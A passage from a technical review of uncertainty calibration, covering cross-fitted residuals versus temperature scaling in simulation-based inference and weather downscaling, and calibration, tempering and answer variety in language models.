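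1. Divide the training examples at random into ten equal parts, called folds.
2. For each fold, train a network on the other nine folds to predict only the mean, by minimizing squared error. For a more accurate mean, train several networks from different random starting weights and average their predictions.
3. For every example, subtract the mean predicted by the networks that did not train on it. The result is called an out-of-fold residual.
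4. Train another network on these residuals to predict their distribution from the observation and the predicted mean.
5. For a new observation, take the mean from the networks of one fold and add the predicted distribution of the residual.

No outcome influences its own predicted mean, so the covariance in the identity is zero. The expected square of each residual is then the true posterior variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. The learned spread therefore accounts for both the mean network's error and the uncertainty that would remain if the predicted mean were perfect.

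In the last step, averaging the networks from all ten folds would give a more accurate mean. But the predictions would be underconfident, because the spread would still reflect the larger errors of the networks from a single fold.

### What one spread factor recovered

Regier compared cross-fitting with temperature scaling on a problem whose exact posterior is known. The problem has 200 hidden numbers, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The observation is those numbers with added noise of variance 0.25. For a number observed as $x$, the exact posterior is a Gaussian with mean $0.8x$ and variance 0.2.

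Regier trained the networks on 10,000 simulated examples. After standard training, in which one network learns the mean and the spread together, Regier fitted a single spread factor on 10,000 newly simulated examples. The table gives averages over ten runs. Log-likelihood is the negative of log loss, so higher is better. Here it is summed over the 200 numbers and measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

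| Method | Reduced chi-square | Log-likelihood | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.095 | −141.30 | 0.234 |
| Standard training and one spread factor | 1.002 | −140.88 | 0.234 |
| Cross-fitting, three mean networks per fold | 0.993 | −128.42 | 0.212 |
| Exact posterior | 1.000 | −122.84 | 0.200 |

The factor corrected the reduced chi-square almost perfectly but raised the log-likelihood by only 0.42 nats. Cross-fitting with just one mean network per fold reached a log-likelihood of −133.92, an improvement of 7.4 nats.

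The earlier formula for the most that one factor can recover predicts this result from the reduced chi-square alone:

$$\frac{200}{2}\left(1.095 - 1 - \ln 1.095\right) = 0.42$$

Most of the remaining loss comes from the means. A Gaussian prediction with a mean squared error of 0.234 and a constant spread of the right size would have a log-likelihood of about −138.5, roughly 16 nats below the exact posterior. The scaled network is about 2 nats lower still, because its standard deviations vary from number to number when they should be constant, as they are in the exact posterior.

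Temperature scaling also had the advantage of a calibration set as large as the training set. Those simulations would probably have been more useful for training. Standard training reached −129.37 with 30,000 examples and no scaling.

### A harder problem, and flows with a reduced chi-square near 1

The gap was much larger on the funnel, a difficult test problem that the statistician Radford Neal introduced in 2003. It also has 200 hidden numbers, but one of them controls how strongly the other 199 affect the observation. The posteriors of those 199 are wide when the controlling number is low, because noise obscures their effect, and narrow when it is high, so the correct spread can differ by orders of magnitude from one case to another.

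With Gaussian predictions, standard training had a reduced chi-square of 1.505 and a log-likelihood of −101.17. Cross-fitting with one mean network per fold had a log-likelihood of 15.28, which is 116 nats higher. Regier did not try temperature scaling here, but the same formula gives a ceiling of

$$\frac{200}{2}\left(1.505 - 1 - \ln 1.505\right) = 9.6$$

This calculation uses the reported average over nine runs. Calculating a ceiling for each run and then averaging would raise the result by about one nat, because the formula curves upwards, but the best possible factor would still close less than a tenth of the gap. Regier left out a tenth run because one extreme test case dominated its reduced chi-square. Pernot also warned about this weakness of the measure.

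Standard training of normalizing flows gives even clearer evidence that the reduced chi-square can miss the main error. The next table adds a smaller problem, called the mixture, which has 20 hidden numbers. Its simulator shifts each observation in one of two opposite directions, and the network is not given the direction. Cross-fitting again uses one mean network per fold.

| Problem and training | Reduced chi-square | Log-likelihood | Mean squared error |
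|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard | 0.979 | −169.66 | 0.306 |
| Gaussian, cross-fitting | 1.000 | −133.92 | 0.224 |
| Funnel, standard | 0.995 | −58.98 | 0.242 |
| Funnel, cross-fitting | 1.068 | 38.09 | 0.045 |
| Mixture, standard | 0.815 | −3.02 | 0.104 |
| Mixture, cross-fitting | 1.001 | −0.81 | 0.092 |

On the two larger problems, the standard flows had a reduced chi-square close to 1, so their spreads were about right on average. Yet they scored 36 and 97 nats worse than cross-fitting, and their means were much less accurate. The ceiling formula assumes Gaussian predictions and does not strictly apply to flows, but these flows had almost no common error in width that a single scaling factor could correct.

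A developer who compared only the reduced chi-squares on the funnel would choose the wrong model, because 0.995 is closer to 1 than 1.068 is.

On the Gaussian problem, where a Gaussian output has exactly the right shape, the extra flexibility of a flow made standard training worse. The flow had a mean squared error of 0.306, compared with 0.234 for the Gaussian output. With cross-fitting, the two outputs had the same log-likelihood.

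### Better means or better residuals

Unlike standard training, cross-fitting trains the mean separately and learns the spread from residuals on unseen examples. Regier separated the effects of these two changes on the Gaussian problem by keeping the same mean networks but taking each example's residual from networks that had trained on it.

The mean squared error stayed at 0.212, as expected. The reduced chi-square rose from 0.993 to 1.150, and the log-likelihood fell from −128.42 to −129.45. Regier concludes that out-of-fold residuals are essential to the method. They are clearly essential for calibration, but they account for only about 1 of the 13 nats of log-likelihood that cross-fitting gains over standard training. Most of the other 12 come from more accurate means.

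The ceiling formula gives 1.02 nats for a reduced chi-square of 1.150, close to the 1.03 nats lost by changing the residuals. So in this problem, spreads learned from training residuals are too narrow by nearly a common factor, and temperature scaling could repair them. The true variance is the same for every number, which makes a common factor more likely here than on the funnel. Temperature scaling recovered so little after standard training because the means were also worse.

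Regier also tried a single mean network with no folds, trained on 80% of the examples, and learned the spread from its training residuals. The log-likelihood was −136.01 and the reduced chi-square was 1.094. Training the mean separately therefore improved the log-likelihood by about 5 nats, even without averaging several networks or learning the spread from unseen examples.

### Other losses and ensembles

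Changing the training loss helped much less. The Gaussian log loss gives little weight to errors where the predicted variance is large, so the network can be slow to learn the mean there. β-NLL offsets this by multiplying each term of the loss by the predicted variance, and it raised the log-likelihood on the Gaussian problem from −141.30 to −140.41. Another method, which trains the mean with squared error and stops the loss for the spread from adjusting the mean directly, reached −141.09. Both methods still learn the spread from training residuals, and the reduced chi-square stayed above 1.08.

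In 2022 Joeri Hermans and colleagues proposed averaging the densities from an ensemble of complete networks to remedy overconfidence in this kind of inference. On the Gaussian problem, an ensemble of ten standard networks had a log-likelihood of −134.79, and an ensemble of thirty had −133.28. The ensembles' means were about as accurate as those from cross-fitting with three mean networks per fold.

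These ensembles were too wide, however, with reduced chi-squares of 0.890 and 0.875. If the $M$ members predict means $\mu_m$ and variances $\sigma_m^2$ for the same number, the variance of the averaged density is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\mu_m-\bar\mu\right)^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. Disagreement among the members adds to the variance, while averaging their means makes the errors smaller. The members can be overconfident and the ensemble underconfident, as also happened with classifiers. On the funnel, the thirty-member ensembles had reduced chi-squares of 0.249 with Gaussian outputs and 0.198 with flows, so their standard deviations were roughly twice as large as they should have been.

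A spread factor below 1 could narrow such an ensemble, though Regier did not test this. On the Gaussian problem, the thirty-member ensemble trails cross-fitting with three mean networks per fold by 4.9 nats. If the ensemble is treated as roughly Gaussian, narrowing it could gain at most about 0.9 nats.

Cross-fitting can use an ensemble without this side effect because it averages the mean networks before it learns the spread, so the residuals already reflect the greater accuracy of the average. With ten mean networks per fold, the log-likelihood rose to −126.41 and the reduced chi-square stayed at 0.993.

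### Reconstructing distant galaxies

Regier's most realistic test involved gravitational lensing. A massive galaxy bends the light from a galaxy behind it, so astronomers see a distorted image of the more distant one. The task was to reconstruct the undistorted source as a 16 × 16 pixel grid from a noisy 64 × 64 image. All the methods used normalizing flows and 10,000 simulated examples. The log-likelihoods are medians over ten runs.

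| Method | Log-likelihood | Reduced chi-square | Mean squared error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.6 | 1.196 | 0.124 | 7 minutes |
| Ensemble of 50 standard networks | 29.8 | 0.810 | 0.104 | 5.8 hours |
| Cross-fitting, one mean network per fold | 60.1 | 1.025 | 0.050 | 1.0 hour |
| Cross-fitting, three per fold | 83.2 | 0.985 | 0.043 | 2.9 hours |
| The same, with ten residual networks | 88.1 | 0.997 | 0.043 | 3.6 hours |

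Standard training was overconfident here, but the ceiling formula suggests that scaling by a common factor would recover about 2 nats. The formula is only a rough guide for flows. Cross-fitting with one mean network per fold gained 57 nats and cut the mean squared error by more than half.

Some of that improvement may come from the design of the networks. Regier tuned the mean networks separately and gave them sixteen wide processing blocks, so they differed from the standard network in more than the training procedure. The comparison with the ensemble rules out training time as the explanation, because the ensemble took longer to train than any version of cross-fitting.

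One calibration test, TARP, favoured standard training. It picks random reference points and checks whether the true source is closer to them than samples from the predicted posterior are. Regier explains that two faults can cancel in this test. A predicted mean too far from the prior mean moves the samples away from the reference points, while too narrow a spread has the opposite effect on the comparison. Another test, which ranks each pixel's true value among the samples, favoured cross-fitting.

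### When cross-fitting stops helping

The benefit shrinks as training data become more plentiful. These are the log-likelihoods on the Gaussian problem, with Gaussian outputs and three mean networks per fold:

| Training examples | Standard training | Cross-fitting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −240.26 | −176.67 | 63.6 |
| 3,000 | −181.89 | −142.58 | 39.3 |
| 10,000 | −141.30 | −128.42 | 12.9 |
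| 30,000 | −129.37 | −125.00 | 4.4 |
| 100,000 | −124.99 | −123.83 | 1.2 |

The benefit of cross-fitting also depends on the number of hidden parameters. With 10,000 examples, cross-fitting and standard training did equally well for two hidden parameters and almost equally well for ten. Standard training was 0.2 nats better for fifty, and cross-fitting was 0.9 nats better for a hundred. On the other two problems, the benefit of cross-fitting was also close to zero for two parameters, but it did not grow steadily as the number increased.

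The problem disappears if the simulator is fast enough to produce new examples for every training step. The network then never trains on the same example twice, so its errors on each new batch are as large as its errors on test data.

The main drawback of cross-fitting is computing time. Regier's smaller problems took less than ten minutes per run because one graphics processor could train all the mean networks at once. When a single network uses the whole processor, as in the lensing test, cross-fitting with ten folds takes roughly ten times as long as standard training. Using fewer folds is faster but leaves each mean network with less training data. On the Gaussian problem, the log-likelihood was −132.93 with two folds, −129.50 with four and −128.18 with sixteen. The two-fold result was still 8 nats better than standard training.

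Cross-fitting may also leave a smaller version of the problem. The second network learns the width and the finer shape of the residual distribution from the same residuals, so these two estimates could interfere with each other as the mean and the spread do. Regier suggests that nested rounds of cross-fitting might help, but the computation required would grow rapidly.

### The same fault in detailed weather maps

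Downscaling, which adds fine detail to a coarse weather map, often uses two networks in sequence. The first predicts an average detailed map. The second, a generative model, turns random noise into plausible residual maps, and adding each of these to the average gives an ensemble. CorrDiff, the system in *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling* (2023), works this way. Its ensembles of 32 maps had too little spread for most weather variables, and the observed values often fell outside the predicted range.

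Kim and colleagues trace this to the residuals from which the second network learns. They show that if the first network has no systematic error on its training data, and the second reproduces the training residuals perfectly, then

$$\text{spread-skill ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared residual in training}}{\text{mean squared residual on new data}}}$$

The values given earlier for their wind maps, 0.55 and 4.29, imply a ratio of 0.36, close to the 0.32 measured for CorrDiff. Training residuals that were too small can therefore account for most of the missing spread.

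Overfitting explains only part of this large gap. The coarse maps came from ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather, and the detailed ones from HRRR, a forecasting system for the United States. The two sources can represent the same storm differently, which makes the correction harder to predict on new data. To test this, Kim and colleagues distorted the coarse inputs by increasing amounts in a set of turbulence simulations. As the distortion grew, CorrDiff's errors increased and its spread-skill ratio fell.

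Their remedy, ReMatch, keeps one year of data out of the first network's training. It matches each training map with maps from that year that have similar coarse inputs and residuals. The matching uses optimal transport, which pairs two collections so that the total mismatch is smallest. ReMatch then replaces each training residual with a weighted average of three held-out ones and adjusts the predicted mean so that the mean and residual still add up to the true map. The second network trains on these altered examples and the held-out year.

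The replacement raised the mean squared residual from 0.55 to 2.19, still only half the value on new data. The remaining gap may be partly because averaging several residuals cancels some of their variation.

The next table compares the remedies on 600 wind maps from 2021, with twelve members in each ensemble. A lower continuous ranked probability score is better.

| Method | Root mean square error | Spread-skill ratio | Continuous ranked probability score |
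|---|---|---|---|
| CorrDiff | 1.83 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| CorrDiff with extra training on held-out residuals | 2.02 | 0.65 | 1.14 |
| CorrDiff with an estimate of the mean's error as an input | 1.86 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| ReMatch, same type of mean network | 1.81 | 0.63 | 1.16 |
| ReMatch, stronger mean network | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.10 |

All four remedies use held-out residuals, and each increased the ratio of spread to error by a factor of about two or more. With the same type of mean network, ReMatch's only clear advantage over the two simpler remedies was a lower root mean square error. Its best results also depended on a stronger mean network, which was already more accurate without any residual model.

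ReMatch needs a calibration set that represents the new data well. In the turbulence simulations, the spread-skill ratio dropped sharply when there was only one calibration example per hundred training examples. ReMatch also matches each wind component separately, so it may not preserve the relationships between them.

Kim and colleagues did not compare these remedies with simple inflation. Multiplying every CorrDiff map's deviation from the ensemble mean by 3.1 would bring the spread-skill ratio to about 1 without changing the ensemble mean's error of 1.83. Its effect on the continuous ranked probability score is unknown.

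Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2026) did try simple inflation in *ArchesWeatherGen*, a global forecasting system with the same two-part design. They trained four mean networks on weather from 1979 to 2018, and a generative model on the residuals from their average forecast. The mean networks' errors were only a few percent larger on new data than in training, but the spread-skill ratio for one-day forecasts was 0.85, so overfitting of the mean probably explains only part of the missing spread.

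Training the generative model further on residuals from 2019, a year the mean networks had not seen, raised the ratio to 0.90 and improved all the other measures of the ensemble. Increasing the generative model's initial random noise by 5% then raised the ratio to about 0.96, with little effect on the other measures.

When Couairon and colleagues instead multiplied the finished residual maps by a common factor, they could correct the spread-skill ratio, but the continuous ranked probability score got worse. They explain that large residuals are distributed differently from small ones, so enlarging a typical residual map does not produce a realistic large one. Extra noise at the start works better because the generative model can still turn it into a realistic pattern.

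## Language models: confidence, stated probabilities and variety of answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it works as a classifier whose classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, so temperature scaling applies to it directly. But people use the word "temperature" for three different adjustments. A developer can fit a temperature to calibrate the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, such as A, B, C and D. If the model writes out its confidence as a number, a developer can rescale that number. And anyone who generates text can set a temperature to make the output more or less random, usually without labelled data. A good value for one of these purposes is generally wrong for the others.

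### How post-training changes confidence

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or automatic rewards for correct answers.

Pretraining favours accurate probabilities because it minimizes log loss, a proper score, but training on a reward for correct answers does not. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right for 70% of questions like it. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always answers A is right 70% of the time. Training on this reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1.

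*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues (2022), is an early study of the subject. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as part of the evidence that pretrained models are often reasonably calibrated but become overconfident after training on human preferences. According to Mattei and Loureiro, who draw on 2025 work by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, pretrained models are fairly well calibrated both for the next token and for the meaning of their answers to questions. Reinforcement learning weakens this calibration, and so does letting the model write out its reasoning before it answers. One likely reason for the effect of reasoning is that the written steps already point to one answer, so the final answer gets a probability close to 1 even when the steps are wrong.

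### Deciding what to flag

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured overconfidence in content moderation. Six open models chose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag) for each of about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmful, from seven collections. A model's confidence was the probability of the letter it chose, after rescaling the two letters' probabilities to sum to 1. Hu fitted one temperature per model on a random half of the texts, measured ECE on the other half, and repeated this 20 times.

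| Model | Fitted $T$ | ECE before | ECE after | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

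Scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Most of these temperatures are far higher than the roughly 1.4 to 2.3 that the image networks in earlier sections needed. At a temperature of 9, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Hu tested all six models only after post-training, so the results don't show how much of the overconfidence came from that stage.

Scaling does not change the last two columns. Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly everything. About 52% of its flags are correct, compared with 66% of its decisions not to flag, as calculated from its error rates. A single temperature cannot correct for this difference. OLMo-2-7B is tied for the lowest ECE before scaling, but it misses more than half of the harmful texts.

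Part of the bias comes from the answer letters. On a collection of moral judgements, OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 3% of the acceptable actions and missed 80% of the immoral ones. When Hu swapped the letters, so that B meant "flag", the model wrongly flagged 73% of the acceptable actions and missed 2% of the immoral ones. A constant preference for one letter adds a fixed amount to the logit gap. Dividing the gap by a temperature shrinks that amount without removing it. The offset $b$ in Platt scaling could remove it, and would also change some decisions.

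Further training can change much more. Hu also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. It wrongly flagged 16.5% of the harmless texts and missed 20.8% of the harmful ones. Its ECE without scaling was 10.9%, slightly lower than the original model's after scaling, so reasoning does not always make calibration worse.

### When the questions change

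Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mixture of texts. Jin and colleagues examined what happens when the fitting and test data differ. They calibrated four preference-trained models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, then tested them on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. For comparison, they also calibrated the models on questions like those in the test.

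Their own method, CALM, adjusts the model during training instead of afterwards. Like vector scaling, it gives each token its own multiplier and offset, but it also changes the model's weights. Training has two linked goals: to find weights that minimize log loss on labelled examples, given the current multipliers and offsets, and to find multipliers and offsets that make the predictions on held-out inputs as spread out as possible, which needs no labels. Solving this exactly would take too much computation for a large model, so CALM uses an approximation that needs only ordinary gradients.

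The table gives the ECE on the multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Unscaled | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions | CALM from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8% | 25.1% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 17.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8% | 9.5% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.2% | 6.1% | 8.8% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.5% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 25.3% |

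A temperature fitted on the wrong kind of data left two of the four models worse calibrated than no scaling. CALM improved calibration on all four and beat this transferred temperature on three. But an ordinary temperature fitted on suitable data was better than CALM on every model, and fitting it took only 1,000 labelled questions.

CALM also has drawbacks that temperature scaling avoids. With Alpaca as the training data, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the Llama model's average score on five standard language tests fell from 72.8% to 67.0%. Results for these two models also varied noticeably between training runs. A deeper weakness is that the spreading of predictions does not naturally stop where confidence matches accuracy, and the log loss on the training examples only limits it.

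Questions with free-form answers need a different measure of confidence, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Jin and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in a group as the model's confidence in it. They trained CALM on one set of factual questions and tested it on another. The average ECE fell from 8.5% to 6.7%, with almost all of the improvement coming from Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They did not report results for a fitted temperature in this test.

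### Confidence stated in words

Developers can't see the token probabilities of some commercial models, so they can only ask the model to write down its confidence. Hu collected token probabilities from the six moderation models and also asked each model to write down its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. The written confidence was better calibrated than the unscaled probabilities for every model. For Qwen2.5-7B, for example, its ECE was 8.6%, compared with 19.5% for the probabilities. But after temperature scaling, the probabilities had a lower ECE than the written confidence for five of the six models, and they were better at separating right decisions from wrong ones for all six.

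That separation matters when a person checks the doubtful cases. If a reviewer checks the half of the texts with the lowest token-based confidence, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the other half is 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all texts. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate falls only from 32.2% to 24.7%. Temperature scaling doesn't change these figures when there are only two answer options.

A developer can apply temperature scaling to a written confidence $s$, which has no logits, by treating $s$ as the probability that the answer is correct and dividing its log-odds by a temperature.

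Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, used a model's stated confidence to decide which multiple-choice medical exam questions it should answer and which to leave to a person. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained with rewards for correct answers to other kinds of question. It was to answer only when its stated confidence was above a cutoff, and at least 75% of those answers were meant to be correct. Even among the answers with a stated confidence of 1.0, only 66.6% were correct, so no cutoff could reach the target.

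The fitted temperature, about 47.9, compressed the model's stated confidences from a range of 0.5 to 1.0 into a range of about 0.50 to 0.62. The highest possible cutoff fell from 1.0 to 0.62, but it selected the same answers, and 66.6% of them were still correct.

The size of that temperature depends partly on an arbitrary detail of the software. A stated confidence of 1.0 has infinite log-odds, which stay infinite when divided by 47.9, so scaling alone would leave it at 1.0. To turn it into 0.62, the program must first have replaced 1.0 with a number roughly one ten-billionth smaller. If it had subtracted one millionth instead, a temperature of about 29 would have had the same effect. The replacement also widens the gap between stated confidences that mean nearly the same thing, since 0.99 becomes 0.52 while 1.0 becomes 0.62. The temperature of 47.9 is therefore not comparable with the temperatures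 of 2.7 to 9.0 in the moderation study.

Choosing better when to abstain requires a different order of confidence, which takes more training. Luo and colleagues compared three rewards. The simplest gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignores the stated confidence. An earlier method called RLCR subtracts a Brier penalty from this. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

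$$c - (s-c)^2$$

Their own method rewards a model for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. It sorts a batch of answers by stated confidence and gives each one a weight of about $-\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of answers ranked below it. The weight is added to the reward if the answer is correct and subtracted if it is wrong. It is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking and 2.3 at the start of the top tenth, so the most confident answers affect the reward most.

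The table shows results on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the same kind as in training.

| Reward | ECE | Accuracy of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 57% | 46.0% |
| Correct answers only | 56% | 45.5% |
| Correct answers with Brier penalty | 5% | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 24% | 66.0% |

The Brier penalty gave by far the best calibration, and the ranking reward gave the best choice of answers. On the medical exams, the model trained with the ranking reward answered only 3% of the test questions, about 38, and got 78.9% of those right. The model trained with the Brier penalty answered about 18 and got 72.2% right. These numbers are too small to show which model is better on medical questions.

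### Tempering tokens and tempering answers

To generate text, software usually divides the model's logits by the chosen temperature, samples a token, adds it to the text and repeats. For a single token, entropy always rises with temperature unless the options are already equally likely. Mattei and Loureiro show that the entropy of a whole answer does not always rise with temperature.

Applying a temperature to whole answers would mean raising the probability of each complete answer to the power $\beta = 1/T$ and rescaling the results. The rescaling needs a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ answers of 20 tokens, so nobody can compute this directly. Scaling one token at a time is easy, but it gives a different distribution. For an answer of two tokens, $x_1$ and $x_2$, tempering the whole answer gives the first token a probability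 proportional to

$$p(x_1)^{\beta}\,\sum_{x_2} p(x_2 \mid x_1)^{\beta}$$

Tempering each token separately leaves out the sum, which depends on how many plausible continuations the first token has.

Mattei and Loureiro's example has two tokens, each either 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. If the first is 0, the second is 1 with probability 0.01, so it is almost certain to be 0. If the first is 1, the second is 1 with probability 0.51, which is a nearly even choice.

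| Temperature | Probability that the first token is 1, tokens tempered | Entropy, tokens tempered | Entropy, whole answers tempered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 1.077 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 1.053 | 0.898 |
| 1 | 0.510 | 1.074 | 1.074 |
| 2 | 0.505 | 1.194 | 1.210 |

When tokens are tempered separately, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy from 1.077 to 1.053 nats. The choice of the first token becomes more even, which adds a little variety. But it also makes 1 a less common first token, and 1 is the token that leaves the second one open. The lost variety in the second token outweighs the gain in the first. (Mattei and Loureiro's written explanation swaps the two branches, but the probabilities they give produce these numbers.)

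The two methods differ even more at low temperatures. The most likely complete answer is 00, with a probability of 0.485, and tempering whole answers selects it almost every time at a temperature of 0.1. Tempering token by token increasingly selects 11 as the temperature approaches zero, because 1 is slightly more likely at each step along that path, even though 11 has a probability of only 0.26. Always choosing the most likely next token can therefore produce an answer that is much less likely than the most likely one.

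The drop in entropy is only about 2%, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how often real language models behave this way. They cite 2023 work by Andy Shih, Dorsa Sadigh and Stefano Ermon, who approximated tempering whole answers and found that this gave a better balance of quality and variety than tempering each token. They also cite a 2024 study by Max Peeperkorn and colleagues, who found only a very weak link between temperature and the creativity of a model's writing.

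### Survey answers that agree too often

Some researchers use language models to simulate how people would answer a survey. This requires the right variety of answers as well as the right average. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by how often two independent answers to the same question match. If a distribution $p$ gives answer $a$ the probability $p(a)$, the chance of a match is

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

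The collision ratio is the chance that two answers from the model match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. Suppose people choose among five options in shares of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, while a model gives them probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5%, 3% and 2%. Two people match 28.5% of the time and two answers from the model match 53.4% of the time, so the ratio is 1.87. The model's answers have too little variety if the ratio is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

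Four small post-trained models were tested on three large surveys: the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies in the United States, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a question. The table gives the median ratio over thousands of combinations of question and group, before any training on survey data.

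| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

Three models gave far too little variety. A higher temperature could bring their ratios to 1, but the earlier example with six outcomes showed that matching the variety does not put the probability on the right answers. Qwen3.5-2B's ratios were already close to 1 without any scaling, yet on every survey at least 32% of its probability, in the median case, would have had to move to other answers to match the human distribution.

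Fine-tuning on real survey responses corrected both errors. With all the training data, every median ratio was between 0.99 and 1.02, and the share of probability on the wrong answers fell to between 6% and 11%. When Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with people whose responses had not been used for training, the ratios were 1.01 to 1.05.

Small amounts of fine-tuning could move the ratio further from 1. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose from 0.99 to as much as 2.22 before it fell again. Noise in the learned probabilities can raise the ratio even when the probabilities are correct on average. If people split evenly between two answers, two people chosen at random give the same answer 50% of the time. If one small training sample leads a model to a 70–30 split and another leads it to 30–70, the average is correct, but two answers from either model match 58% of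 the time. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all the median ratios stayed within 10% of 1.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that a model close enough to the human distribution must have nearly the right variety:

$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Here $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ is the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the two chances of a match differ by at most 10 percentage points. But a small difference between these chances does not guarantee a small divergence, as Qwen3.5-2B's survey answers show.

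### Programs with too much variety

Language models do not always produce too little variety. Skobelev and colleagues asked the same four models to write Python programs for 2,647 problems that people had already solved. Two programs are almost never identical, so the researchers compared their structure. They turned each program into a tree of its instructions and counted the parts they had to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into another.

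By this measure, programs from both Gemma models were more alike than people's solutions, while those from both Qwen models were more varied. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Raising the temperature to increase variety would move the Qwen models further from the human level. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1, raising them for the Qwen models and lowering them for the Gemma models.

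The comparison leaves out programs that Python could not read. One model initially produced enough readable programs for only 986 of the problems. But the ratios still moved towards 1 when the researchers used the same problems before and after fine-tuning.

### One attempt or many

Variety is also useful when software can check the answers. A developer can then let a model attempt a task many times and keep any attempt that works. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

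$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The average of this chance over all tasks is called coverage.

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 pretrained models with their post-trained versions on multi-step tasks that use software tools. Post-trained models were usually better on the first try, but pretrained models often solved more tasks given enough tries. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the pretrained version of Gemma-4-31B solved over 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 tries, while the post-trained version solved 56%. The pretrained version was already ahead after about three tries.

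Post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma-4-31B solved on all 128 tries from 0% to 26%, and the share it never solved from 12% to 44%. Some of the tasks it never solved may still be solvable, since a task with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Oh and colleagues also tested the pretrained models with a simple prompt and more tolerant software for reading their output. They did not use these with the post-trained models, which performed worse with them.

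Using a single sampling temperature involves a similar trade-off, between accuracy on one try and coverage, the chance of getting at least one right answer in several tries. Suppose a model has two tasks, each with one right and one wrong answer, and picks the right answer with probability 0.90 on the easy task and 0.02 on the hard one. Doubling the temperature changes these probabilities to 0.75 and 0.125. Average accuracy on one try falls from 46% to 44%, while average coverage with ten tries rises from 59% to 87%. The best temperature therefore depends on the number of tries, which is unrelated to calibration.

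Using separate temperatures for easy and hard tasks can avoid the trade-off. Halving the temperature on the easy task and doubling it on the hard one gives 56% accuracy on one try and the same 87% coverage with ten. Oh and colleagues use this idea during reinforcement learning. Their method estimates how difficult each prompt is for the model, then raises the sampling temperature for hard prompts and lowers it for easy ones. In two test environments, models trained this way had higher first-try accuracy and higher coverage than models trained at a fixed temperature.

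## Tests that separate a scale error from a structural one

A model's uncertainty can look right on average even if it contains no information about individual cases. Some calibration checks measure only these averages, so a model with a large structural error can pass them. More revealing tests measure the errors that remain after scaling.

### A calibration check that random numbers can pass

Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, define calibration for regression through predicted intervals. Let $F_X$ be the predicted cumulative distribution function for input $X$, which gives the probability that the outcome is at most any given value. The model is calibrated if, for every $p$ between 0 and 1,

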